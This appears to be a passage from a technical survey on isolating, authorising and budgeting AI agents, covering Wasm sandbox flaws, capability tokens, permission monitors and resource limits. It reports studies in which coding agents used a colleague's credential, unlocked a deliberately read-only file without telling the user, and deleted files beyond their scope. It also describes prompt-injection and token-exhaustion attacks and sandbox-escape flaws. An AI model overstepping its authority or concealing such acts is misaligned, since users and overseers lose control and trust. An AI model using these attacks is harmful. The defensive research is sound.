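Some of the most instructive errors were in the functions that carry out file requests. In these cases, the module stayed within its memory and the compiler worked as intended. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) describes a host that lets a module change a directory's contents but only read the files in it. Opening a file with an option that empties it first should have counted as writing, but the host lacked the one line of code needed to record that, so a module could erase files it was only supposed to read. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) announced the release that fixed the error.

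NVD's *CVE-2026-58494 Detail* records another way around read-only access. A module could move a protected file into a directory where the module had more rights, or give the file a second name there, and then overwrite it. Wasmtime checked the permissions on the two directories but did not compare the permissions on files in them.

A third error would have been more serious for the weather tool. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8. According to stack.watch's entry, a module that could write to at least one directory could read and write every file the host process could reach, on Macs and on Linux systems without a newer feature for opening files safely. The weather component can write to its cache directory, so a hostile version could create a symbolic link there to the developer's home directory and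 open it with a slash added to the end of the link's name. It could then read the login key or change a file that the command shell runs at start-up.

Other Wasm runtimes have had similar flaws. OSV's *CVE-2024-38358* (2024) describes a symbolic link that led out of the permitted directory in Wasmer. Limits on which websites a module can contact have had gaps too. In CVE-2026-119130, a module could supply a complete web address where Wasmtime expected only the part after the site's name. If the permitted site was a proxy, it might forward the request to a forbidden site.

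These are the same kinds of error that Java's library methods could contain, but in a much smaller set of functions. An operator can reduce the risk by granting a tool fewer functions. Without a cache, the weather tool would have been slightly slower, but the symbolic-link attack would have had no directory to start from.

An attacker who escaped Wassette's sandbox would gain Wassette's own authority, which on a laptop is normally the user's. Microsoft compares Wassette's isolation to that of modern browser engines, but browsers usually also restrict the process that runs a page's code, as Native Client did with its outer sandbox. Microsoft's diagram of Wassette shows no such layer between the server and the host. An operator can add one by running Wassette in a container or a process sandbox.

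### Tools that share a process

Wassette can run components from several publishers inside one server process. This saves memory and time but exposes the components to side-channel attacks, which extract information from effects such as timing. The best known are the Spectre attacks. Before a modern processor finishes checking that an address is in bounds, it may read the data there on the prediction that the check will pass. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed its cache. An attacker can then work out the data by timing later reads.

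MicroVMs on one machine have a related problem, but WebAssembly components in one process also share an address space. If the processor guesses wrong while running one component, it might read a key that belongs to another. *Security*, WebAssembly's official security model, acknowledges that timing attacks remain possible.

Wasmtime's developers describe its protections against Spectre as "basic". The compiler adds safeguards to function-table lookups and to one kind of branch. It can also protect bounds checks on ordinary memory, but Wasmtime omits these checks by default because the processor's memory protection catches stray accesses. In a discussion archived in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2022), a contributor said that a planned hardware feature would do little against attacks on the processor's prediction of indirect jumps. zwasm, a smaller runtime, has no hardware-level protection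 against Spectre, according to its documentation.

Data can also leak without Spectre. One of the April advisories described how Wasmtime's option to reuse memory between modules could expose one module's data to the next. The Wasmtime team rated the issue low severity.

A Spectre attack is probably not the main concern on a developer's laptop with a few tools from known publishers, since the flaws in host functions are easier to exploit. It matters more for a service that runs tools from many customers. Such a service should put each customer's components in a separate process or microVM, even though this gives up some of Wasm's efficiency.

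### What has to be rewritten

A developer can't run an ordinary MCP server in Wassette. Microsoft says that existing servers have to be rewritten as components, and that even existing Wasm modules need adapting. It called porting the biggest barrier to adoption in 2025 and said it was working on tools to help.

Rewriting is not enough for some servers. WASI has no standard function for starting another program, so a tool can't use it to run Git, a compiler or a database client. Libraries that contain machine code for a particular processor must first be compiled to Wasm, and some depend on operating system features that WASI doesn't provide. *MCP-SandboxScan*, which looks for tools that leak data, runs portable tools under WASI but also has a mode for unmodified MCP servers. For the agent with the failing test, Wasm can confine some of the tools but not the shell or the tests.

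Microsoft promises fast start-up, near-native speed and less memory use than containers, but gives no measurements. McDonald, writing for a competing vendor, says a complete server can be smaller than a megabyte. Both claims are plausible for small tools, but neither vendor reports a test of agents doing real work. Wassette also lacks limits on memory and processor time, which are planned for future versions.

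### Python in the browser with Pyodide

Rewriting is less of an obstacle when the model writes a new program for each request. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to Wasm, so it can run a model's Python inside a web browser. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* uses it for an assistant that draws charts. In the simplest version of such an assistant, the server runs the model's code, and a malicious script can take over the server. In NVIDIA's version, the server sends the user a web page containing the code, and the user's browser runs the code and draws the chart.

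This avoids the problem that defeated rexec and pysandbox. A script can still reach any function in the interpreter, but the whole interpreter is inside the Wasm module, as Stinner advised, so the function for opening files can open only Pyodide's virtual files.

NVIDIA claims that running Python in the browser with Pyodide is more robust than filtering the code and lighter than using containers or virtual machines. The greater robustness follows from the design. Whether it also gives "host and user isolation", as NVIDIA claims, depends on the setup, because Pyodide normally lets Python code use the JavaScript functions of the page around it. If that page belongs to the application where the user is logged in, an injected script may be able to read the user's data there and act in their name without the login key on the user's disk, which it can't read. A developer can prevent this by running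 Pyodide in an isolated frame or on a separate web address with no access to the user's session.

Package support is another limit. Pyodide can install many Python packages, including some with C code, but not all. In NVIDIA's example of a blocked attack, the script failed because the hacking package pymetasploit3 was not available. A missing package also stops any legitimate script that needs it, and it doesn't stop an attacker who can manage without it.

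### How much agents use Wasm

There is little evidence of use in 2026. Microsoft says it uses Wassette itself, but doesn't say for which products or how often. Microsoft's *Releases* lists version 0.4.0, from 4 February, and GitPedia's *Wassette* still listed it as the latest in mid-June. The packaged program from that release can't contain the Wasmtime fixes of April or later, so anyone who relied on it in June was running an old version of Wasmtime. Whether a given flaw affected them depended on their processor and settings.

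ToolPro is a research system, and McDonald's article demonstrates a toolkit without reporting any customers. Smolagents offers Python in Wasm as one of several options. None of the three Anthropic products described earlier uses Wasm as its main boundary. For now, Wasm suits small tools that a developer writes for it or ports to it, such as the weather lookup. Operators still need a container or a virtual machine for an agent that runs whatever the project requires.

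## How can an agent hold and pass on only the authority a task needs?

A container or a Wasm runtime limits what code can reach on the host but does little to limit what the code can do elsewhere with a valid credential. An agent with a developer's ambient authority can use every saved login and any key it finds.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* tested what models do with a credential that isn't theirs. The researchers continued 100 real coding sessions, using a language model to simulate the user's messages and the tools' output. The simulated user asked the agent to upload its changes and propose them to the project. The agent's own credential failed, but a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Each of three models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of its 100 runs. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that switching accounts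 might be risky but still submitted the work under the colleague's name. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the proposal.

These rates may be too low, because in some runs the model never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. The test involved no attacker. The agent could read the file and the service would accept the key, so only the model's judgement could stop the agent from using it.

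### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse authority that someone gave it deliberately. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that can read a company's personnel database because it does administrative work. An employee who has no access to the database asks the assistant to show everyone's salaries. If the assistant runs the query with its own permissions, it becomes a confused deputy and the employee gets the data.

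The employee has logged in properly, and the assistant is allowed to read the database, so separate checks on each of them would pass. The assistant should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

That rule is not enough against prompt injection. Suppose a planted comment tells the agent with the failing test to read the developer's login key. The developer started the agent and is allowed to read that key, so a check on the developer's permissions would pass too. The agent should therefore have less authority than the person it works for.

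### From permits to capabilities

Telescript provided part of the answer in the 1990s with permits that a host or a parent agent could narrow. An assistant working for the employee would carry her permit, so it would have no right to the salaries, because she had none to pass on.

But a permit is an access list, like Wassette's policy file, so it doesn't tie each action to the resource the current request is about. Object capabilities make that connection. In E, a programming language from the late 1990s, a program can use an object only if it holds a reference to that object. It gets the reference either by creating the object or from a program that already has one.

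*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that a deputy becomes confused when it mixes up its own authority to act with someone else's choice of what to act on. A capability is a reference that carries both the choice of resource and the authority to use it. The employee would have to give the assistant a reference to the salary table to have it read, and she doesn't have one. This protection works only if the assistant uses the caller's reference and not one of its own.

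An E programmer can weaken a capability by putting a small object in front of it. The object might forward requests to read a file but refuse requests to write to it. The programmer can also give it a switch that stops all forwarding, which revokes the access. WASI's directory handles follow the same tradition.

A language model can't hold a capability in this sense, because it produces only text and can write any name. The harness has to keep the real references and give the model labels for them, so that a label the model invents refers to nothing.

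### A grant that can only shrink

Under attenuated delegation, if agent A holds the permission set P and passes the set Q to agent B, then Q must be a subset of P (Q ⊆ P). If B passes R to agent C, then R ⊆ Q, and therefore R ⊆ P. No agent in the chain, however long, can receive a permission that A lacked.

Permissions can also expire. Tallam defines the authority of the last agent in a chain as the intersection of all the sets along it, counting only permissions that are still valid:

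effective authority = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

If every grant followed the subset rule and nothing has expired, the intersection is the last set, Pₙ. But if A loses access to a repository, the intersection no longer includes it, so B and C lose access at the same moment, even though their own grants still list it. Tallam's code applied the rule correctly in every trial and made each decision in under ten microseconds, but he has not yet tested the whole design with live agents.

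Macaroons put this rule into a credential. A macaroon is a token to which its holder can add conditions, called caveats, but from which it can't remove them. Suppose the agent with the failing test has a macaroon that lets it read and write a whole repository. At 14:00 it starts a subagent to look for similar failures in the `tests` folder. The subagent only needs to read that folder for ten minutes.

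The method uses a keyed hash function H, which combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code.

1. The repository service has a secret key k. It issued the agent's token with the signature s₀ = H(k, token identifier).
2. The harness adds the caveat "read only" and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "read only").
3. It adds "folder: tests" and computes s₂ = H(s₁, "folder: tests").
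4. It adds "before 14:10" and computes s₃ = H(s₂, "before 14:10").
5. It gives the subagent the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures.

When a request arrives, the service starts from k and repeats the calculation. It accepts the request only if the result equals s₃ and all three caveats hold.

| Subagent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Read `tests/cart.py` at 14:03 | Allowed |
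| Write to `tests/cart.py` at 14:03 | Refused, because the token is read-only |
| Read `config/keys.txt` at 14:03 | Refused, because the file is in another folder |
| Read `tests/cart.py` at 14:11 | Refused, because the token has expired |
| The same request with the time caveat deleted | Refused, because the signature doesn't match |

The subagent would need s₂ to delete the time caveat successfully, and it can't calculate s₂ from s₃. It can give a helper access to a single file by adding a fourth caveat, without contacting the service.

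Anyone who copies the token can still use it until 14:10. The service also has to interpret paths correctly, or a request for `tests/../config/keys.txt` might get past the folder caveat. And if the subagent runs under the same account as its parent, it may find the original token on the disk and use it without the added caveats. Macaroons therefore work best with a sandbox that hides other credentials.

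The subset rule also doesn't limit what agents can achieve together. Suppose a test file contains planted instructions and the subagent copies them into its report. The parent reads the report, follows the instructions and changes the repository, even though the subagent never exceeded its authority.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats every communication link between agents as two-way for this reason. Its method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can communicate directly. It keeps only arrows whose potential reach across a company's systems meets a threshold the company sets. An analyst then looks for dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and has no results from live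 agents.

### Permissions that outlive a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools that ends permissions when the work that justified them is done. A time limit is cruder, because the subagent may finish after two minutes or need twenty. Someone first writes a contract for the task that lists the initial permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, the events that end permissions, and the actions that are always forbidden.

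In one PORTICO example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from `api.py` into `serialization.py`. It starts with access to `api.py` and its test. If it asks for the packaging notes, PORTICO refuses because the contract doesn't allow access to them. If it asks for `serialization.py`, PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles, and any later attempt to use them fails. The model can't extend or end a permission by claiming that the subtask is unfinished or complete, because PORTICO relies on events from trusted software, such as a test run that the monitor itself started.

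Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the subtask had ended. PORTICO refused every time, while the other version always allowed it. In six further cases involving writes through an old handle, PORTICO blocked all the writes and the other version allowed them. These tests confirm that revocation works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work.

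Agents succeeded less often under PORTICO's restrictions than with a fixed list of allowed tools. On 37 small coding tasks, which Santos-Grueiro ran five times each, they succeeded in 87% of runs with PORTICO and 97% with the fixed list. When he removed the option to request more permissions, success fell to 21%.

In a separate set of 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, agents did something forbidden in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with the fixed list, in 86% with a coarse sandbox and in none with PORTICO. PORTICO's result is less impressive than it looks, because the same contract defined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, no agent did anything forbidden under any of the arrangements, so those tasks can't show a security benefit.

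PORTICO also needs every action to go through a tool it monitors. Cancelling a permission doesn't erase what the model has already read. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long people take to write contracts, which may determine whether anyone uses the system.

### Policies for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) controls the tools instead of the task. It gives the example of an MCP server advertised as looking up places on Google Maps. The server's code replaces Google's address with an attacker's, which it assembles from lists of numbers so that a casual reader won't notice.

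AgentBound gives each server a manifest, modelled on Android's app permissions, that lists the files, network access and secrets it needs. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything else. Unlike Wassette, AgentBound works with existing servers.

Bühler and colleagues collected 296 popular servers and generated manifests automatically from their source code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied said the permission categories covered everything their servers needed, and that 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes. AgentBound blocked most threats from several malicious servers and added an average of 0.6 milliseconds of delay.

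A manifest generated from a server's code describes what the server does, which may not be what it should do. A generator that recognized the disguised address might simply list it as a requirement, so someone still has to review the manifest. A manifest also can't prevent misuse of a permission it grants. A mail server needs permission to send mail, and AgentBound cannot detect that a particular message contains stolen data.

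### Rules that agents cannot relax

SEAgent tracks how a request reached a tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home where guests can leave messages but only the owner can have the assistant open the front door. A guest might leave a message that tells the assistant to open the door, then wait for the owner to ask for new messages.

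SEAgent labels agents, tools and databases, and records the path of each interaction between them. An administrator writes rules about those paths, and SEAgent can allow an action, block it or ask the user. A rule could, for example, stop a guest's message from leading to the tool that opens the door. This is mandatory access control, meaning neither the agents nor their users can relax the rules. SEAgent also borrows from information-flow control.

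SEAgent reduced attack success to 0% in tests that included two public sets of prompt-injection attacks. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as an agent with no protection. But Ji and colleagues assumed that the tools were trustworthy, which excludes the fake maps server, and that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to, which excludes the agent that borrowed a colleague's account.

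Progent checks individual tool calls against a policy. Ji and colleagues argue that it and similar systems concentrate on simple injections and single calls, and so overlook long conversations and groups of agents. That could matter in cases like the smart-home attack, because reading messages and opening the door are both normal actions for the owner's assistant. However, Ji and colleagues designed a competing system, and a simple check on each call is easier to understand than a graph of every interaction.

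Open Agent Passport also decides whether to allow a tool call before the call runs. According to Rashidi, its designers reported that attack success fell from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming nobody had compromised the enforcement software. A policy that refused every call would also score 0%, so the result means little unless we also know how much legitimate work the strict policy allowed. Rashidi also notes that none of the enforcement systems he reviewed deals with mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

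### Session tokens and OAuth

Many services already have their own way to represent authority. When someone logs in to a website, for example, the browser stores a session token and sends it with each request. A browser agent that uses this session can do whatever the user can do there. An agent asked only to comment on one GitLab issue can also edit other issues, and GitLab can't easily distinguish the agent's requests from the user's.

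A filter between the agent and the website can narrow that access. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the browser's web requests instead of its mouse clicks. The screen position of a click doesn't show what the click will do, but the resulting request shows which issue the agent is trying to change. The website's developers have to explain what its requests mean.

MCP servers often handle logins badly. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that some servers perform no authorisation checks at all. Many others check once and store the resulting credentials without tying them to the agent that asked. If a user connects a mail server for one assistant, a different agent that can reach the same server may be able to read the mail without a new login, which makes the server a confused deputy. Fewer servers tie the authorisation to the caller and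 require new authorisation when another agent connects.

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without their password. The service issues a token limited to certain scopes, such as reading a calendar. This is much better than sharing a full session. But the service decides which scopes exist, and it may not offer one as narrow as access to a single folder for ten minutes.

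Rashidi describes a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for identifying users, with credentials for agents. It would also translate permissions that people write in ordinary language into rules an auditor can inspect, though the translation could misstate what the user meant. Companies could keep their existing login systems, which makes adoption more realistic than it would be for an entirely new credential.

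The service at the end of a chain also needs to know which person the request came from. Another proposal in Rashidi's review uses cryptography to tie each permission to the context in which someone issued it. Its analysis shows that one unverifiable agent undermines the checks on every agent later in the chain.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

All of these designs require someone to specify what an agent may do, but for open-ended work nobody knows that at the start. For example, the agent with the failing test may find the bug in a file that nobody expected it to open. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires, but acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance.

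PORTICO lets the agent ask for more permissions as it works, and the rise in success from 21% to 87% shows that this helps considerably. But the agent can get only the extra permissions that the contract's author foresaw. Ending a permission too early can also keep the agent from finishing its task. In further runs on real projects, agents finished 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when they kept their permissions until the end. Some contracts closed access too soon or offered no way to regain it.

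An operator can also rule out access a task will never need without knowing exactly what access it will need. For example, repairing a test almost never requires the production database or a colleague's account. SEAgent's rules work this way: they can forbid a path from a guest's message to the front door without listing everything the owner might ask for.

The objection therefore shows that exact least authority is usually out of reach, but it doesn't justify giving an agent the whole account. An operator also notices when a permission is too narrow because the agent gets stuck, but may not notice one that is too broad until it is misused.

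### Actions that are allowed but unwanted

A harder objection to answer is that an agent can do damage with permissions it legitimately has. *Overeager Coding Agents* describes a request to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, a backup that is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products in the example deleted the backup.

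The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether they stated what the agent was authorised to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent exceeded that authority.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

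The much-quoted rise from 0.0% to 17.1% comes from Claude Code running another company's model, though Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar rise. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files.

The choice of harness had a larger effect. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The researchers had switched off the permission checks, so the 27.7% figure does not describe Claude Code with its usual prompts.

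In the tidying example, the agents had authority over the whole folder. An agent that could delete only the two junk files would have left the backup alone. But working out which files are junk is most of the task, and a user who had already done that would hardly need the agent.

Telling the agent its limits helps, but not reliably. In another test from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the agent needed to edit a file marked read-only. The three models each got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. The researchers then added a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 runs.

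The read-only mark was weak protection because the agent's account could remove it. In one run without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had locked the file deliberately, then unlocked it and carried on without telling the user. If software outside the sandbox had made the file read-only, the agent could not have changed that setting.

Making actions reversible may be the best remedy for mistakes an agent makes within its legitimate permissions. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review and keeps snapshots so that the user can undo them. A user could restore `.env.old`, for example. Snapshots don't help with an email the agent has already sent or a record it has deleted on another company's server.

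### Isolation and access control on the same test

An operator with limited time might want to know whether a stronger sandbox or a finer permission system would prevent more harm. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolation and six on access control, and found that none compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, which isolates an agent's tools from one another. IsolateGPT completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless work, while SEAgent did about as well as the unprotected agent. But this part of the comparison measured usefulness, not resistance to attack, and Ji and colleagues were testing their own system. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a coarse sandbox and did measure forbidden actions, but he used his own scenarios and scored the results against PORTICO's contracts.

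A fairer test would give the same tasks and attacks to agents with a microVM, with a permission system, and with both. People who had not designed any of the defences would write the attacks, and the results would count legitimate tasks left unfinished as well as successful attacks. The combination would probably do best, because the two approaches protect different things. For the agent with the failing test, a microVM can keep the login key out of reach, but only a narrower credential can limit what the agent does to the repository it has to change.

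## How can a host limit what agent code consumes?

A program that stays inside its sandbox can still harm the host by using too many resources. Suppose the agent with the failing test writes a script with an endless loop. The script can't read the developer's login key, but it can occupy the processor, fill the memory, or start so many processes that the developer can't open a terminal to stop it. If the loop calls a paid service, it also runs up a bill, which isolating the script doesn't limit.

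### Telescript's allowance and JRes

Permits in General Magic's Telescript capped what each mobile agent could use. The caps mattered because agents ran unattended on other companies' servers, where, as White points out, their owners were less likely to notice misbehaviour. *More crypto in real life…* (1994), a mailing-list message about the system, explains that Telescript measured an agent's overall allowance in units called teleclicks. The limits protected users from paying when a programming mistake made an agent run out of control, and protected service providers from malicious agents.

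When Telescript destroyed an agent for exceeding a limit, the agent's results could be lost with it. An agent could therefore set itself a stricter temporary limit, and if it exceeded that limit, it received an error it could handle. White's shopping agent used a temporary limit to keep its reserve for the trip home.

Java's applet sandbox controlled which files and addresses an applet could reach, but not how much processor time or memory it used. In 1998, researchers at Cornell University published JRes, which tracked the processor time, memory and network traffic of each thread. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. The host could set limits and choose what happened when a thread exceeded one. Czajkowski, Mayr and colleagues applied JRes to database servers that let users add their own functions (*Resource Control for Java Database Extensions*).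 Java alone addressed some of the security problems of running those functions, but one user's function could still interfere with other users by consuming too many resources.

### Whom to charge, and how to stop

Counting processor time by thread is misleading when one thread works on behalf of another. If an applet asks a shared service to decode a large image, the service's thread uses the processor time, although the applet caused the work. Java's garbage collector poses a similar problem because it frees unused memory for every applet at once. Memory use is also hard to attribute fairly, since one applet may create a large object and drop it while another still refers to it.

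Stopping code safely is also difficult. Java had a method that stopped a thread at any point and released its locks, which keep other threads from using data while it is being changed. If the thread was halfway through updating a shared list, other threads could then use the damaged list. For this reason, Sun advised developers against using the method from Java 1.2 onwards.

Running each script in its own process reduces both problems. The kernel tracks each process's processor use, and when it kills a process, it can reclaim the memory without damaging another program's data structures. But killing a script while it is writing a file to the shared project folder still leaves the file incomplete. Killing the script also can't undo a database change it has already sent to another machine.

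### Limits on processes, Wasm modules and microVMs

On Linux, containers get their resource limits from control groups:

1. The host creates a group and sets its limits on processor time, memory and the number of processes.
2. It starts the script in that group. Any process that the script starts joins the same group, so the script can't escape the limits by starting helpers.
3. The kernel adds up the group's processor time over short periods, often 100 milliseconds. Once the group has used its quota, its processes wait for the next period.
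4. If the group reaches its memory limit, the kernel first tries to free some memory, for instance by dropping cached file data. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in the group.
5. If the group has reached its process limit, an attempt to start another process fails.

A Wasm runtime can also count instructions. With Wasmtime's fuel option, the compiler adds counting code to the module, and the host sets how many units of fuel the module can use. Most instructions use one unit. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime stops the module or returns control to the host, which can supply more. The same program with the same input will run out at the same point whether the machine is fast or slow, but the counting slows the program down.

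Wasmtime's epoch deadlines add less overhead than counting a module's instructions. The host increases a shared counter at regular intervals, and the module compares the counter with its deadline whenever it enters a function or repeats a loop. However, the amount of work the module completes before the deadline depends on the machine's speed and on what else is running.

These options protect a host only if someone turns them on. Microsoft's Wassette, for example, runs on Wasmtime but doesn't yet offer such limits.

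A microVM has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of virtual processors. A program outside it can also set a limit on elapsed (wall-clock) time and destroy the whole machine when the time is up.

Suppose each pass of the endless loop takes 10 milliseconds of processor time, executes 20 million Wasm instructions and keeps another 1 MiB of memory. For simplicity, assume it runs equally fast in all three environments and the interpreter itself uses no memory. The table applies each limit separately.

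| Limit | Setting | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Processor quota | 50 ms in every 100 ms | Runs 50 passes a second instead of 100, and never stops |
| Memory | 1 GiB | The kernel kills it after about 1,024 passes, or 10.2 seconds |
| Processes | 100 | No effect, because the loop starts no processes |
| Fuel | 5 billion units | Stops after 250 passes, or 2.5 seconds |
| Epoch deadline | 30 ticks of 100 ms | Stops after 2.9 to 3 seconds, or 290 to 300 passes |
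| Wall clock | 60 seconds | Stops after 6,000 passes, having taken about 5.9 GiB |

On a machine half as fast, the fuel limit would still allow 250 passes, but they would take 5 seconds. The epoch deadline would still stop the loop after about 3 seconds, after only about 150 passes.

An operator needs several of these limits together. Podala Narasimha gives an example of a sandbox with one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. The memory limit would stop the loop above, but a loop that discarded its data could run forever on the one processor unless the operator added a time limit.

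### Costs that arise outside the sandbox

Now suppose the loop sends one request a second to a service that charges 10 cents per request. It uses almost no processor time, memory or fuel, because it spends nearly all its time waiting. Only the wall-clock limit stops it, after it has spent $6. Without that limit it would cost $360 an hour.

The agent itself spends money in the same way. On each turn, it sends the growing record of its work to the model again, and the provider charges by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. The model runs on the provider's machines, so a control group on the developer's laptop can't limit how much it computes.

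As in the Java charging problem, the party that causes a cost may not be the one that pays it. MCP's sampling feature lets a tool server ask the user's agent to run a prompt on the agent's model. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) explains that a malicious server can use this to run its own work at the user's expense. If the agent's maker charges a flat subscription, the maker pays for the extra model calls instead of the customer.

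Agents can also use up other people's capacity. Podala Narasimha's list of threats includes an agent that keeps restarting or resizing a company's services because each attempted repair triggers the next. The agent's own sandbox may be nearly idle while this happens.

### Tools that prolong the work

An attacker can make an agent consume more without making it fail. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered the text of harmless MCP servers so that one request became a long series of calls. The altered text instructed the model to include a long list of numbers with each call and to continue through a series of numbered segments. The server returned only progress notices or requests to correct the list until the last segment, when it returned the genuine answer.

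The team tested six models in a simulated agent on 464 requests from two public benchmarks. The attack made the models produce 65 to 658 times as many tokens. With one set of requests, Llama 3.3 went from 260 tokens per request to 81,830, and its energy use rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. In 96.2% of these cases, the attack worked and the final answer was correct. Other work running on the same hardware slowed by about half on average.

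The multiples exaggerate the differences between models. Mistral Large had the highest, 658, because it normally needed only 87 tokens and produced 57,255 under attack. Seed-32B had the lowest, 65, but produced more tokens under attack, 85,037. All the tasks normally took a single tool call, so a long coding task that already uses many tokens would probably show a much smaller multiple.

Newer models remain vulnerable to a less conspicuous attack. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes one against a business service that lets customers add tools to its agent. A customer adds a tool that truthfully reports whether the staff directory has finished updating, then asks the agent to create a channel for the team and confirm that the update is complete before it stops. If new updates keep arriving, the agent keeps checking, and the service provider pays for the checks.

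On one such task, the model Qwen3.8-27B normally made 5 tool calls. Under attack, it made 40 when the harness allowed 40 turns and 200 when the harness allowed 200. Both times it stopped only because it reached the limit, so the size of the increase reflects the harness's setting as much as the strength of the attack. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 made 26 calls on a version of that task and stopped by itself, but on another benchmark its requests to outside services rose 94-fold, from 29 to about 2,720.

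Neither part of this attack looks dangerous alone. Qwen never called the added tool when given the original request. Five scanners found nothing wrong with any of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues submitted, though some research detectors flagged a few. The Safe-Tcl designers' warning that individually safe features can be unsafe together applies here too. Yu and colleagues simulated the directory updates and chose the tasks, so their results show that the attack can work but don't measure how often it would succeed against a commercial service. A harness could also avoid many of the model calls by checking the status itself at increasing intervals and calling the model only when the status changed.

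In Zhou and colleagues' tests, caps on tokens and tool calls limited the most an attack could consume, but the attack usually still worked and used up most of what the cap allowed. Caps apply in the same way to wasteful tasks and difficult ones.

### Loops without an attacker

Ordinary programming mistakes can also keep an agent running indefinitely. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches agents' source code for loops that call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public projects and found 74 possible faults. By reading the code, they confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects.

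In one project, the agent requests a plan from a model and tries again whenever it can't interpret the answer. If the model keeps returning badly formatted plans, each new request adds to the bill. An assistant published by NVIDIA had a similar loop, which added a request for "a real output" after each empty answer, so each retry cost slightly more than the last.

The confirmed faults affect less than 1% of the projects, but the program missed at least seven others, and the researchers didn't measure how often the loops run away in practice. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected reports from affected users and found 63 confirmed cases of overspending in 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. The most severe was one user's unintended bill of about $2,150. Khan looked for projects where people had complained about costs, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it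 is.

A host can't yet rely on models to prevent this by watching their own spending. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how much more of their budget they would need. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at the estimates, with a correlation of about 0.35. A Telescript programmer could write a fixed rule that made an agent hold back enough of its allowance to get home. A harness can similarly reserve part of the budget for saving the work and reporting what remains unfinished. Such a reserve would often be useful, since *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) notes that running out of money or turns is among the most common ways agents' test runs end.

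### Dividing a budget among subagents

Permissions and budgets behave differently when an agent delegates work. An agent can give ten subagents permission to read the same folder without losing its own access. If it has $10 and gives each of them permission to spend $10, the total could reach $100. The shares that it hands out, plus what it keeps, must add up to no more than the original budget:

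b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Here B is the original budget, b₀ is the parent's remaining share, and the other terms are the subagents' shares. Telescript's shared allowance followed the same rule.

Subagents that draw on one common balance can break the rule by accident. Suppose $1 is left, and two subagents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough money for an 80-cent model call, and together they spend $1.60. A safer harness works as follows:

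1. It estimates the most that the call could cost.
2. It checks the balance and subtracts the estimate in one step that no other subagent can interrupt.
3. If the balance is too low, it refuses the call.
4. After the call, it returns any unspent money to the balance.

Khan ran the unsafe version 30 times, and it exceeded its budget every time, while three safer versions never did. One of them was his own library for the Rust programming language, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to use a budget again after giving it away. An ordinary Python counter with a proper lock did just as well, so the library's advantage is that it catches the mistake when a programmer forgets the lock.

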